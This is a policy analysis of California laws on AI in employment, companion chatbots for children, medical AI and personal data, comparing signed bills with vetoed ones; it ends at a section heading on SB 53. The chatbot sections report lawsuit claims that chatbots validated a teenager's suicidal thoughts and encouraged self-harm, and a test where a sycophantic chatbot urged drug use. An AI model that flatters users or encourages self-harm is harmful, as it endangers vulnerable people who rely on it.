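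SB 947 leaves the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions in force, but complying with it might also take many dismissals outside those rules. An employer that follows SB 947 properly will have a person check the software's recommendation before dismissing a worker. If that person can change the result, the software no longer substantially replaces human judgment, and the agency's rules may not apply.

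Neither the signed law nor the veto's reasoning helps much with hiring. SB 947 still barely covers the small model that ranks job applicants, though that model met two of Newsom's 2024 criteria on use. Existing discrimination law applies to the model, and so will the privacy agency's rules if the employer is large enough and no human really reviews the ranking. Connecticut has gone further. According to the National Law Review, employers there must, from October 2027, tell applicants and employees when they are interacting with automated tools for employment decisions, and give written notice before using one to make such a decision. If Connecticut employers comply without much trouble, Newsom's objection to SB 7's notices will look weaker.

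### The unions' case and the employers' case

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 and had backed SB 7. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, told BenefitsPRO (2025) that "bosses should have souls". Senator Jerry McNerney added that companies already sold more than 550 products for monitoring or managing workers, and that some systems had led to workers being fired by mistake. When the legislature passed SB 947, McNerney's office described it as the first law of its kind in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

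The unions and their allies cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in a letter to legislators, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. In the survey, 60 percent of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers, and 20 percent of those said they let it make final decisions without human input. That would be about 12 percent of all the managers surveyed, which is enough to justify concern, but ResumeBuilder is a commercial website, and managers may have meant very different things by a final decision.

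The letter also cites Amazon warehouses, where algorithms set speed quotas that led workers to skip bathroom breaks. SB 947 would help a worker whom such a system wrongly recommended for dismissal, but it does not limit the quotas, which California covers in a separate law. The stronger argument for SB 947 is that losing a job is serious, the software makes mistakes, and a human check is a small burden on an employer compared with the harm of a wrongful dismissal.

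The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947. Its coalition argued that the bill covered businesses of every size and even low-risk systems, would expose small employers to costly lawsuits, might discourage the development of tools that reduce human bias, and undid amendments made to SB 7. The Assembly committee called SB 947 significantly narrower than SB 7. Both were partly right about the June version, which had dropped the advance notices and the limit on ratings but also banned predictions of workers' behaviour for employment decisions and required employers to give workers much more detailed information on request. The legislature removed those additions before the final vote, so the Chamber got some of what it wanted even though the bill was signed.

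According to Mondaq (2026), the Chamber also objected that the bill had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". This is a good criticism of the word "primarily", although a vague standard can also help an employer avoid the duties. The League of California Cities, county governments and school administrators also opposed the June version, which, like the final law, covered public employers.

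Both bills let a collective bargaining agreement waive the law if it does so explicitly and includes its own protections for workers against management by algorithm. This gives unions an advantage, because they could use SB 947 as a minimum and trade the waiver for stronger terms, such as a right to appeal.

Technology companies also opposed the earlier bill, SB 7. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, Lilly (2025) asked Newsom on behalf of the trade group NetChoice to veto SB 7 and four other bills, arguing that they would harm free expression and the state's competitive economy. In his message on SB 7, Newsom objected to the bill's scope and usefulness and used neither of NetChoice's arguments. The changes in SB 947 show that he was willing to sign a bill that met his objections.

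### Workplace surveillance and layoffs

On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom approved two other laws on AI at work. AB 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, restricts AI surveillance of workers, including the collection of neural data (recordings of brain or nerve activity). It also bans employers from using AI to predict a worker's emotional state from biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face scan or voice recording), according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. For example, a call centre could not analyse its employees' voices to predict who was becoming angry.

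AB 1883 fits Newsom's stated criteria better than almost any other bill because it concerns sensitive data and a specific use, and applies regardless of model size. Unlike SB 7, it targets particular practices instead of requiring notices about a wide range of software. It shows that Newsom would accept outright prohibitions on employers if they were narrow. SB 947's exemption for systems required by federal law or contracts, which covers aircraft development and defence work, also comes from AB 1883. SB 7's exemption was much looser and could have covered almost any federal supplier.

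The other law requires employers to notify workers in writing when AI is the reason for a mass layoff. California already required larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, so the law mainly adds a duty to disclose AI's role. Unlike the AI bills Newsom signed in September 2024, this law deals with layoffs, but it does not restrict them.

The law will be hard to enforce when an employer has several reasons for cutting jobs. A company that replaces half its customer service staff with a chatbot may also be losing money, and its managers may prefer to blame the economy. If employers answer honestly, the notices telling people why they lost their jobs could also give the state a record of which jobs AI is replacing and how quickly. Newsom had asked for this sort of evidence in 2024.

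## Chatbots and children

On 13 October 2025, the day he vetoed SB 7, Newsom signed SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's bill on companion chatbots, which have ongoing, human-like social relationships with their users. Hours later he vetoed AB 1064, another bill on companion chatbots (Newsday, 2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written the failed bills on automated decisions, also wrote AB 1064. SB 243 and AB 1064 were both meant to stop chatbots from harming children, but AB 1064 was much stricter.

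### The deaths behind the bills

The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis that also includes the veto message, describes three cases involving teenagers and chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025. His parents' lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him advice on methods. In the third case, from Texas, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to hurt himself.

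These are claims in lawsuits, and a few cases cannot show how common such harm is. But the analysis describes a mechanism that makes more cases likely. Developers train chatbots partly to please users in the short term, which can make the chatbots "sycophantic", or too ready to agree. In one test, researchers gave a chatbot a scenario about a taxi driver trying to quit methamphetamine, and it encouraged him to take some to get through the week. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew part of a ChatGPT update four days after release because it flattered users too much. Sycophancy is especially dangerous for lonely or suicidal teenagers.

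Setzer used a product designed for talking to fictional characters, while Raine used a general-purpose assistant. A law limited to products sold as companions would therefore not have covered Raine's case, one of the two best known.

### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. It exempts some video game characters, simple voice assistants, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service. It sets no threshold for model size or company revenue.

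Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. They must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and they must publish details of the protocol.

As signed, the law had three further duties towards users whom the company knows to be minors:

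- tell them that they are talking to AI;
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These reports should give the state better evidence than a few lawsuits would.

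SB 243 was a modest law. A child who lied about their age would not get the extra protections unless the company knew they were a minor. The disclosure duty would probably have done little for Raine, since most people who use ChatGPT know that it is software. The suicide protocol is more relevant to his case, but the law lets the company decide most of what the protocol says.

### What AB 1064 would have required

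AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. The full text, in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), lists six kinds:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering mental health therapy without direct professional supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
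- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting agreement with the user ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- putting the user's engagement ahead of the other five rules.

The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 for each violation. Children who suffered harm could have sued for actual and punitive damages. From 2027, companies would have had to treat a user as a child unless they had reasonably determined otherwise.

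The words "not foreseeably capable" made the bill unusually strict, and stricter than SB 1047, which set a standard of reasonable care. A language model can produce almost any text if a user presses it for long enough, and developers cannot test every conversation. After the reported cases, a company would have struggled to argue that it could not foresee its chatbot sometimes saying something dangerous. Read literally, the bill could have made a company liable for offering a chatbot even if the chatbot had good safeguards and rarely failed.

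### The arguments over AB 1064

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, argued that the harms came from design choices. Companies build chatbots that imitate friendship and keep children talking, although children are less able than adults to tell the imitation from real friendship. In a letter that the California Legislature quotes, the group and its allies wrote that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025. About a third of users reported a negative experience. That second figure comes from the bill's sponsor and includes discomfort, so it is weak evidence of serious harm, but the share of teenagers who had tried the products shows that their use extended far beyond a small group of troubled users.

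TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, ran social media ads urging people to ask Newsom to veto AB 1064. The ads claimed the bill would harm innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). A year later, TechNet and similar groups said lawmakers should strengthen parental controls by enforcing current laws instead of passing new ones. Stronger controls would help families who know there is a problem. But when Newsom signed the 2026 law, Raine's mother said that she and many other parents had not understood the dangers, and AB 1064 would have protected children whose parents did nothing.

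The most detailed objections came from a coalition led by another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The coalition pointed out that a chatbot that knows nothing about a user could encourage an eating disorder by giving ordinary weight-loss advice. It also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks if Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. These are good criticisms of the clause on factual accuracy, but they are much weaker against the clauses on self-harm and sexual content. Lawmakers could have amended the accuracy clause and kept the rest.

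The coalition predicted that companies would simply bar minors, including from tutoring and translation tools. Newsom adopted this argument.

### The veto message

Newsom acknowledged that young people had had "disturbing" and sometimes dangerous interactions with chatbots, and that society had a responsibility to respond. He described SB 243 as his response. He supported Bauer-Kahan's goal but wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots.

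Newsom also argued that keeping teenagers away from AI would leave them unprepared for living with it as adults. He said they need to learn how it works and how to judge its answers, including how to spot bias and misinformation. He promised to work with the legislature on a bill for the next year that would build on SB 243 and keep AI "safe, age-appropriate, and in the best interests of children".

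In the message, Newsom does not mention the penalties, the private lawsuits, or the clause on factual accuracy. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that it was unclear what changes would satisfy him. But he does identify one main fault and commit to a replacement, which is more than he did in the SB 1047 letter.

Whether AB 1064 would have led to a total ban depends on how it defined a companion chatbot. The definition covered systems that remembered earlier conversations or preferences to personalise later ones, asked unprompted emotional questions, and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have offered minors a version that lacked at least one of these features. For example, a maths tutor that never asks how a student is feeling would not have qualified, even if it ran on the same model as a companion.

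The industry coalition argued that nobody could separate a chatbot from the model underneath. That seems wrong, since companies can change a chatbot's memory, instructions and filters without building a new model. But the definition was unclear in borderline cases, and a cautious legal department might have preferred to exclude minors rather than argue in court about what counts as an emotional question. Two weeks after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company was facing lawsuits, so its decision supports the prediction that liability can lead companies to exclude children. It also suggests that such a ban need not extend to every AI tool a child might use.

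### The same objection as in SB 1047?

When he vetoed SB 1047 and AB 1064, Newsom endorsed the aim of each bill but feared that rules written for the worst outcomes would also affect harmless activity. He thought SB 1047 would affect even the "most basic functions" of large systems, and that AB 1064 would affect chatbots that minors could use safely.

The objection is stronger against AB 1064, which would have let children use chatbots only if companies met a condition that perhaps none could meet. Any children who lost access would have been the people the bill was meant to help, whereas the burden of SB 1047 would have fallen on a few rich developers.

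AB 1064 regulated a particular use of AI by a vulnerable group, whatever the model's size, and much of what children tell these chatbots is sensitive. It therefore did not have the fault that Newsom emphasised most in 2024, but he still vetoed it, as he did SB 7, which also focused on use.

### From the ballot to Adam's Law

In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media called the veto "deeply disappointing" and blamed it on pressure from technology companies. By December, Bauer-Kahan planned to reintroduce her bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025).

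Common Sense Media also proposed a ballot initiative, which would have let voters pass a law without the governor's signature. OpenAI proposed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two combined their proposals. They appear to have later dropped the joint measure in favour of legislation. The threat of a vote probably helped the bill's supporters, because it gave both Newsom and the industry a reason to negotiate.

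The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote it together. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version, but OpenAI publicly supported the law the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

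The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. From January 2027, companies must either determine each user's age, mainly from information that phones and app stores provide, or give everyone the protections meant for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) emphasises this choice. The requirement closes a gap in SB 243 by protecting children whose age the company does not know, but it can also affect adults. A company that gives everyone the protections must keep the children's time limits and other default settings on for each user until it actually knows that the user is an adult.

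Most other duties begin in July 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* calls these assessments annual, but in the text their timing depends on releases.

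By default, a child can talk to a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations are off, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The legislature had said in AB 1064 that safeguards work less well in long conversations, and the limits address that weakness.

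If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. CalMatters reported that companies would have to alert parents, but for threats they can choose the crisis line instead. Once a company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable.

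The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave a six-month gap in protections for children, which lawmakers probably did not intend. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so they should lapse on 1 January 2027. Their replacements do not start until 1 July. Until then, a company would apparently have no specific duty under either law to remind children to take breaks or to keep sexually explicit images from them. The suicide protocol would stay in force.

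### Audits and lawsuits

SB 1119 also requires independent child-safety audits, which neither 2025 bill did. A company must have its first audit by January 2029, or before first releasing a companion chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. It also needs an audit before any major change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and tested its safeguards. The Attorney General receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary.

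Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need an audit until 2032. This exemption resembles SB 1047's exclusion of cheaper models, and Newsom's 2024 warning about a false sense of security applies here too. Character Technologies, the company in the Setzer case, is probably well below the limit. Revenue is a poor measure of danger here because a small company can build a harmful companion chatbot with someone else's model. The exemption is less serious than the one in SB 1047 because small companies must still meet the other duties.

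Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. If a company negligently broke the rules for 1,000 children, the maximum would be $5 million. AB 1064 would have allowed $25 million if a court counted one violation per child. Families can sue under SB 1119 for actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Unlike AB 1064, SB 1119 does not expressly provide for punitive damages.

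### How much of AB 1064 came back

SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. The table matches AB 1064's six categories with the closest rules in the new law.

| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Closest rule in SB 1119 (signed) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating | The same, with clinical standards for disordered eating | Very small |
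| Unsupervised therapy, or discouraging a child from seeking help | No diagnosis or treatment except by regulated medical devices, and no discouraging a child from seeking help | Stricter on treatment |
| Encouraging harm to others or illegal activity | Encouraging physical or severe emotional harm to others | Leaves out most other crimes |
| Erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Obscene material, sexual abuse material and romantic interest in the child | Narrower on sexual content, broader on romance |
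| Putting agreement ahead of accuracy or safety | Excessive praise or flattery | Drops factual accuracy |
| Putting engagement ahead of the other rules | Discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns, plus default time limits | More specific |

The legislature restored most of AB 1064's list and added to it. For example, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, asking a child for gifts to keep the relationship going, or telling a child to hide their chatbot use from parents. The only apparent retreat that may matter in practice is on sexual content, because "obscene" has a narrow legal meaning that may not cover some explicit conversations.

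SB 1119 does not include AB 1064's condition on children's access to chatbots. Suppose a 15-year-old uses an elaborate role-play to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot then encourages him to drink. Under AB 1064, the company could have broken the law by offering him the chatbot at all, if it could have foreseen this kind of failure. Under SB 1119, it can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable safeguards. This is harder on families, who may have to argue about the quality of the company's testing, but it lets the company lawfully serve children without promising that its chatbot will never fail.

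That change addresses Newsom's main objection. He accepted nearly everything else, including costly duties that AB 1064 did not contain, such as audits and risk assessments. His stated reason for the 2025 veto therefore looks sincere, although OpenAI's support must have made SB 1119 easier to sign. The law also shows that he would accept testing before release and outside checks, two of the main parts of SB 1047, at least when they concerned a specific product and a harm that had already occurred.

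### Toys and social media

On the same day, Newsom signed SB 867, which bans companies from making or selling toys with built-in chatbots for children under 16 for four years, according to Mondaq. This is the kind of outright ban he had feared AB 1064 would become. It fits his earlier reasoning fairly well because it is temporary and teenagers can still learn about AI in other ways, such as by using a chatbot on a computer. A toy is also a poor way to learn how to judge AI's answers. But the ban covers toys that might turn out to be safe, so Newsom was willing to act before there was much evidence about them.

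The two bills were part of a package of 13, which also made social media companies liable for harm to children, expanded age checks and strengthened duties to act on child abuse material. The most controversial was AB 1709, which bans social media companies from offering "addictive" features such as autoplay and personalised feeds to users under 16. CalMatters reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for a veto because it thought the definition was so broad that the law would amount to a full social media ban for under-16s.

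Newsom had made almost the same objection to AB 1064, but he signed this bill anyway. Supporters can answer that children may keep their accounts if a platform offers a version without the banned features. National Law Review's *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING?* explains that a platform that cannot offer such a version must delete the children's accounts. But AB 1064 would have let companies do something similar, by offering minors a chatbot without the features that made it a companion.

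## Medical AI and sensitive personal data

Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether an AI system is used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Medicine meets all three criteria, since it involves hospitals, diagnoses and patient records. Newsom signed five bills on medical AI between 2024 and 2026 and vetoed two. His record on personal data is also mixed. Of the 25 major AI and privacy bills that reached him in 2026, he vetoed only three, according to the National Law Review. Two dealt with medical AI and the third with the sale of sensitive data.

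### Insurance decisions and messages to patients

SB 1120, from 2024, regulates how health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and therefore whether to pay for it. An insurer may use software in this process, but the software may not deny, delay or change a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. For example, if an algorithm predicts that most people with a broken hip can leave a nursing home after 17 days, the insurer could not stop paying for a particular patient on day 17 based on that prediction alone.

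Software may still approve treatment on its own, because the law requires human review only where a mistake could deprive someone of care. SB 947 similarly requires human review for dismissals. Neither specifies how long a reviewer must spend on each case, which is a weakness in both.

AB 3030, from the same year, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health. They must disclose in each message that AI produced it and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, as are those that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. Under AB 3030, as under the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, fewer duties apply when a person checks the AI's output. But a patient may never learn that AI wrote a message if their doctor skimmed and approved it.

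In 2025 Newsom signed AB 489. It bans wording, in an AI system or its advertising, that implies a licensed health professional is giving the advice, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law restricts how companies present a chatbot but does not stop them from offering one that discusses symptoms or depression.

### The 2026 laws on clinical software

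AB 1979 and SB 503 regulate clinical decision support systems, which are AI systems that help clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. One example is hospital software that warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both laws take effect in January 2027.

Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the main duties under AB 1979. Health facilities, clinics and doctors must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgment whenever an AI system informs a patient's care. They may not let AI perform functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or let it direct unlicensed staff in performing them. Licensing boards can treat violations as unprofessional conduct. AB 1979 also makes companies that offer health care chatbots to the public follow the state's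 medical confidentiality law, so what people tell these chatbots gets much the same protection as what they tell a doctor.

SB 503 requires developers and health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify AI systems that could foreseeably give some patients worse access, care or results because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of bias. If a company trained a skin cancer detector mostly on pictures of pale skin, for instance, it would have to tell hospitals how well the training data represented different groups. The hospitals would have to monitor how the detector performed on their own patients.

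SB 503 may come closer than any other law Newsom signed to what he seemed to want in 2024. It applies to a high-risk use, regardless of the model's size. But it also requires developers to assess risks and document them for others, as SB 1047 would have. Newsom signed SB 503 even though ATA Action (2026), a telehealth lobbying group, had asked him to veto it.

### What the vetoed health bills would have added

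SB 903, by Senator Padilla, was about AI in psychotherapy. AB 2575, by Assemblymember Ortega, was mainly about clinicians who disagree with decision support software. The table compares their main provisions with the closest law Newsom signed.

| Subject | Closest signed law | What the vetoed bill would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy from a chatbot | AB 489: the chatbot may not pass as a licensed professional | SB 903: no direct therapy by AI unless the federal Food and Drug Administration has cleared it |
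| Patients' consent | AB 3030: disclosure of some AI-written messages | SB 903: informed consent before AI records, transcribes or screens a patient |
| Diagnoses and treatment plans | AB 1979: reasonable steps to preserve the clinician's judgment | SB 903: a licensed professional must approve those that AI generates in psychotherapy |
| Overriding the software | AB 1979, as above | AB 2575: no retaliation against staff for following or rejecting its advice |
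| Lawsuits over harm | AB 316 of 2025: a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | AB 2575: a defendant may not escape liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI |

(AB 316 of 2025 is unrelated to the 2023 truck bill with the same number.)

### The psychotherapy veto

SB 903 had almost no opposition in the legislature. The Senate gave it final approval 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that an overburdened mental health system had led people to turn to chatbots for help, sometimes with tragic results. The sponsors included associations of psychologists and family therapists. In a press release from Senator Padilla's office, the head of the family therapists' association warned that software can miss emotional cues, worsen a psychotic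 episode or tell patients what they want to hear. Therapists have a financial interest in limiting competition from chatbots, but the teenagers' cases behind SB 243 involved similar failures.

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom wrote that the bill's definitions and scope were so broad that it would harm legitimate clinical tools not intended to replace therapy. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a medical blog's close reading of the veto letters, adds that he objected to requiring professionals to directly approve routine screening results.

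The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions worth up to three points each. Under SB 903, software could have added up the points, but a professional would have had to interpret the total. At two minutes per patient, reviewing 1,000 results would take about 33 hours. The review would add little for most patients. But one question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, and a total of three is much more serious if all the points come from that question. A narrower bill could have required review only for worrying answers, much as SB 1120 requires a human for denials but not for approvals.

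Some groups that objected to the breadth of SB 903 would accept it with changes. A hospital coalition opposed the bill unless it was amended, but acknowledged in a letter published by the California Hospital Association that lawmakers had already tightened or removed several definitions. The state board that licenses many therapists took the position "support if amended" on the July version (California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026)).

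Newsom's reasoning is less persuasive on chatbot therapy. Twenty days before the veto, he had signed SB 1119, which limits companion chatbots that diagnose or treat children. SB 903 would have applied a similar but stricter rule to everyone. Adults can judge the risks better and may have no affordable alternative, which are reasons to treat them differently. But this part of the bill mainly targeted tools other than the ones Newsom wanted to protect, which he described as never meant to replace therapy.

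The veto leaves a gap in protection for adults. AB 1979's ban on AI doing a professional's work applies to health providers, so it probably does not stop a technology company from selling a therapy chatbot directly to the public. The company would have to keep conversations confidential and avoid implying that the chatbot is a licensed therapist. If the product counts as a companion chatbot, the company would also need the suicide protocol that SB 243 requires.

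Other states regulate AI therapy differently. Nevada bans companies from offering AI mental health chatbots, while Utah allows them if they disclose that they are AI (National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026)). Colorado also allows them but will stop health plans from paying for AI therapy.

Newsom supported SB 903's aim, but his stated objection was that the bill covered too much, and he invited a narrower one. Cost was another possible objection, since the expense to licensing boards was unknown but potentially significant, according to a fiscal analysis from the California Legislature.

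### Clinicians who disagree with the software

AB 2575 would have let health workers complain to the Labor Commissioner if an employer punished them for relying on a decision support system or for refusing to. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2575* (2026) summarises an April version that would also have made hospitals and clinics tell staff they could override the system when their professional judgment required it.

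Newsom objected on practical grounds, writing that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Suppose software recommends giving a large amount of fluid to a patient with suspected sepsis, but the nurse knows that the patient has heart failure, which makes extra fluid dangerous, and waits for a doctor. If the hospital disciplined the nurse, it would probably claim that the delay was poor care. The Commissioner would then have to decide whether the nurse was medically right to wait.

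He also thought the bill's test for retaliation, whether an employer had acted "solely based on" the worker's decision, was impractical. This seems right, because an employer can nearly always point to a second reason, such as lateness or a previous complaint. Lawmakers could fix both problems and keep the bill's aim by using a looser test and having a medical licensing board advise on the clinical question, since these boards will already be enforcing AB 1979.

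Newsom's objections do not apply to AB 2575's other main provision, which concerns lawsuits. A "superseding cause" is a later event that breaks the legal link between someone's mistake and the harm that follows. If software recommends ten times the right dose and a doctor accepts it, the developer might argue that the doctor's failure to notice the error was a superseding cause. The bill would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system (CalMatters, 2026). It would not have made developers automatically liable. They could still have presented other evidence about causation and the doctor's share of the fault, according to an earlier analysis by the California Legislature.

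Nonalgorithmic points out that Newsom did not discuss this provision in his message. A year earlier he had signed AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI. AB 2575 would have limited their ability to blame the clinician instead. Without AB 2575, AB 1979 may help developers in court, because they can now argue that clinicians are legally expected to exercise independent judgment. Clinicians must use that judgment but have no specific protection if it leads them to go against software that the hospital bought and wants staff to follow.

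### Opt-out signals

The data bills are relevant to Newsom's criterion because they regulate personal information that companies can feed into AI, though they are not specifically AI laws. California's consumer privacy law treats some of this information as sensitive, including health details, precise location, genetic data, religion and sexual orientation.

California's privacy law lets people tell a business not to sell or share their information. Some browsers offer an opt-out preference signal, a setting that sends this request automatically to each site a person visits. Websites already had to honour the signal in 2024, but only a few browsers could send it, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Newsom Vetoes Bill*. AB 3048 would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to include the setting. It would also have let people use the setting to limit how businesses used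 their sensitive information (MultiState (2024)).

Newsom vetoed AB 3048 on 20 September 2024, nine days before SB 1047. PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes California Privacy Bill That Upped Consumer Data Control* reported that he did not want to require operating systems to include a privacy signal when no major mobile system had one, and that he thought developers should make design decisions. This is a weak reason to reject a bill meant to make companies add a setting they had not added themselves.

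He also wrote that most browsers either had the option or let people "download a plug-in with the same functionality". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, replied that Chrome, Safari and Edge, which together had nearly 90 percent of the market, did not offer the option, and that Safari did not accept a plug-in.

About a year later, in October 2025, Newsom signed a successor, AB 566. It requires browsers to include an opt-out setting that is easy to find and use, starting in January 2027. The law leaves out mobile operating systems, whose inclusion had been his main objection. He no longer insisted that developers should settle design questions first, at least for browsers.

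The compromise matters for sensitive data because much of it comes from phone apps, and a browser signal doesn't stop a fertility app from selling what its users enter. AB 566's signal also seems to cover only the sale and sharing of information, without AB 3048's limit on other uses of sensitive data.

Newsom vetoed another privacy bill that September, AB 1949, which would have banned businesses from selling or sharing minors' information without consent. He objected in the *AB 1949 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that businesses would have to distinguish adults from minors whenever they collected data. That objection is weaker now that California has enacted AB 1043, which passed in 2025. Under that law, phones and app stores will pass a user's age range to app developers from 2027, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes.

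### A ban on selling sensitive data

AB 1542 would have gone much further than an opt-out setting by banning businesses from selling or sharing Californians' sensitive information, even with their consent. In *AB 1542* (2026), a letter asking for a veto, the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group, supported stronger protection for this information but called an outright ban too broad.

Newsom agreed, calling the "categorical ban" a step too far, Grande (2026) reported in Law360. He questioned the unintended consequences of removing consumers from the process, and wrote that the 2026 state budget had not adequately provided for the cost, according to Mondaq. This is the clearest objection to cost in any of these vetoes, but more money would not have resolved his objection to the method.

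His point about choice has some merit because California defines a sale broadly, to include exchanging information for anything of value, not just money. Someone might willingly let an app pass on their health data in return for a discount, and AB 1542 would have prevented that.

But the current law protects adults mainly by letting them object, which requires them to know what is happening. If a company sells records of which phones have visited an addiction clinic, most of the phones' owners have probably never heard of the company and will not ask it to stop. A ban would have protected them without their having to act. Lawmakers could also have required businesses to get clear permission before each sale, which would have let consumers decide while still protecting those who did nothing. Another possibility is a narrower ban, like Connecticut's ban on selling precise location data, which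 took effect on 1 October 2026.

Newsom signed SB 923 on 27 September 2026. Californians could previously make a business delete only the information it had collected directly from them. The bill extends this right to information about them that the business got from other sources, such as data brokers (companies that trade in information about people they have no direct relationship with). The business may keep a record of the request and the minimum information needed to ensure the data stays deleted. Companies that operate only online must also let people submit requests through a web form or similar tool. Previously, they only had to provide an email address.

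SB 923 could affect AI developers that buy personal data, because AB 1008 confirmed in 2024 that privacy law covers personal information stored in AI systems. However, removing one person's details from a trained model is much harder than deleting a row from a database, and the law excludes much publicly available information.

SB 923 helps people who learn that a business has their data and ask it to act, while AB 1542 would have helped people who never ask. Newsom has generally preferred laws that rely on people making requests. In his AB 3048 message, he cited a 2023 law he had signed that lets people ask all registered data brokers to delete their information with a single request. That system opened in August 2026 and covers more than 500 brokers. In 2025 he also signed SB 361, which requires brokers to disclose whether they have sold or shared personal data with developers of generative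 AI in the past year.

Newsom supported the aims of SB 903, AB 2575 and AB 1542, but that is weak evidence of what he would have accepted, since a governor loses little by praising a bill he rejects. His signature on AB 566 is better evidence of what he would have accepted in the case of AB 3048. The three 2026 bills will probably not get a similar test, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027 (CBS News' *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026)) and any narrower versions will most likely go to his successor.

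## SB 53, the frontier-model law Newsom signed in 2025

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, also by Senator Wiener. The experts he had enlisted on the day of the veto had by then finished their study, and he relied on it heavily when he explained why he signed the bill.

### The expert group and its report

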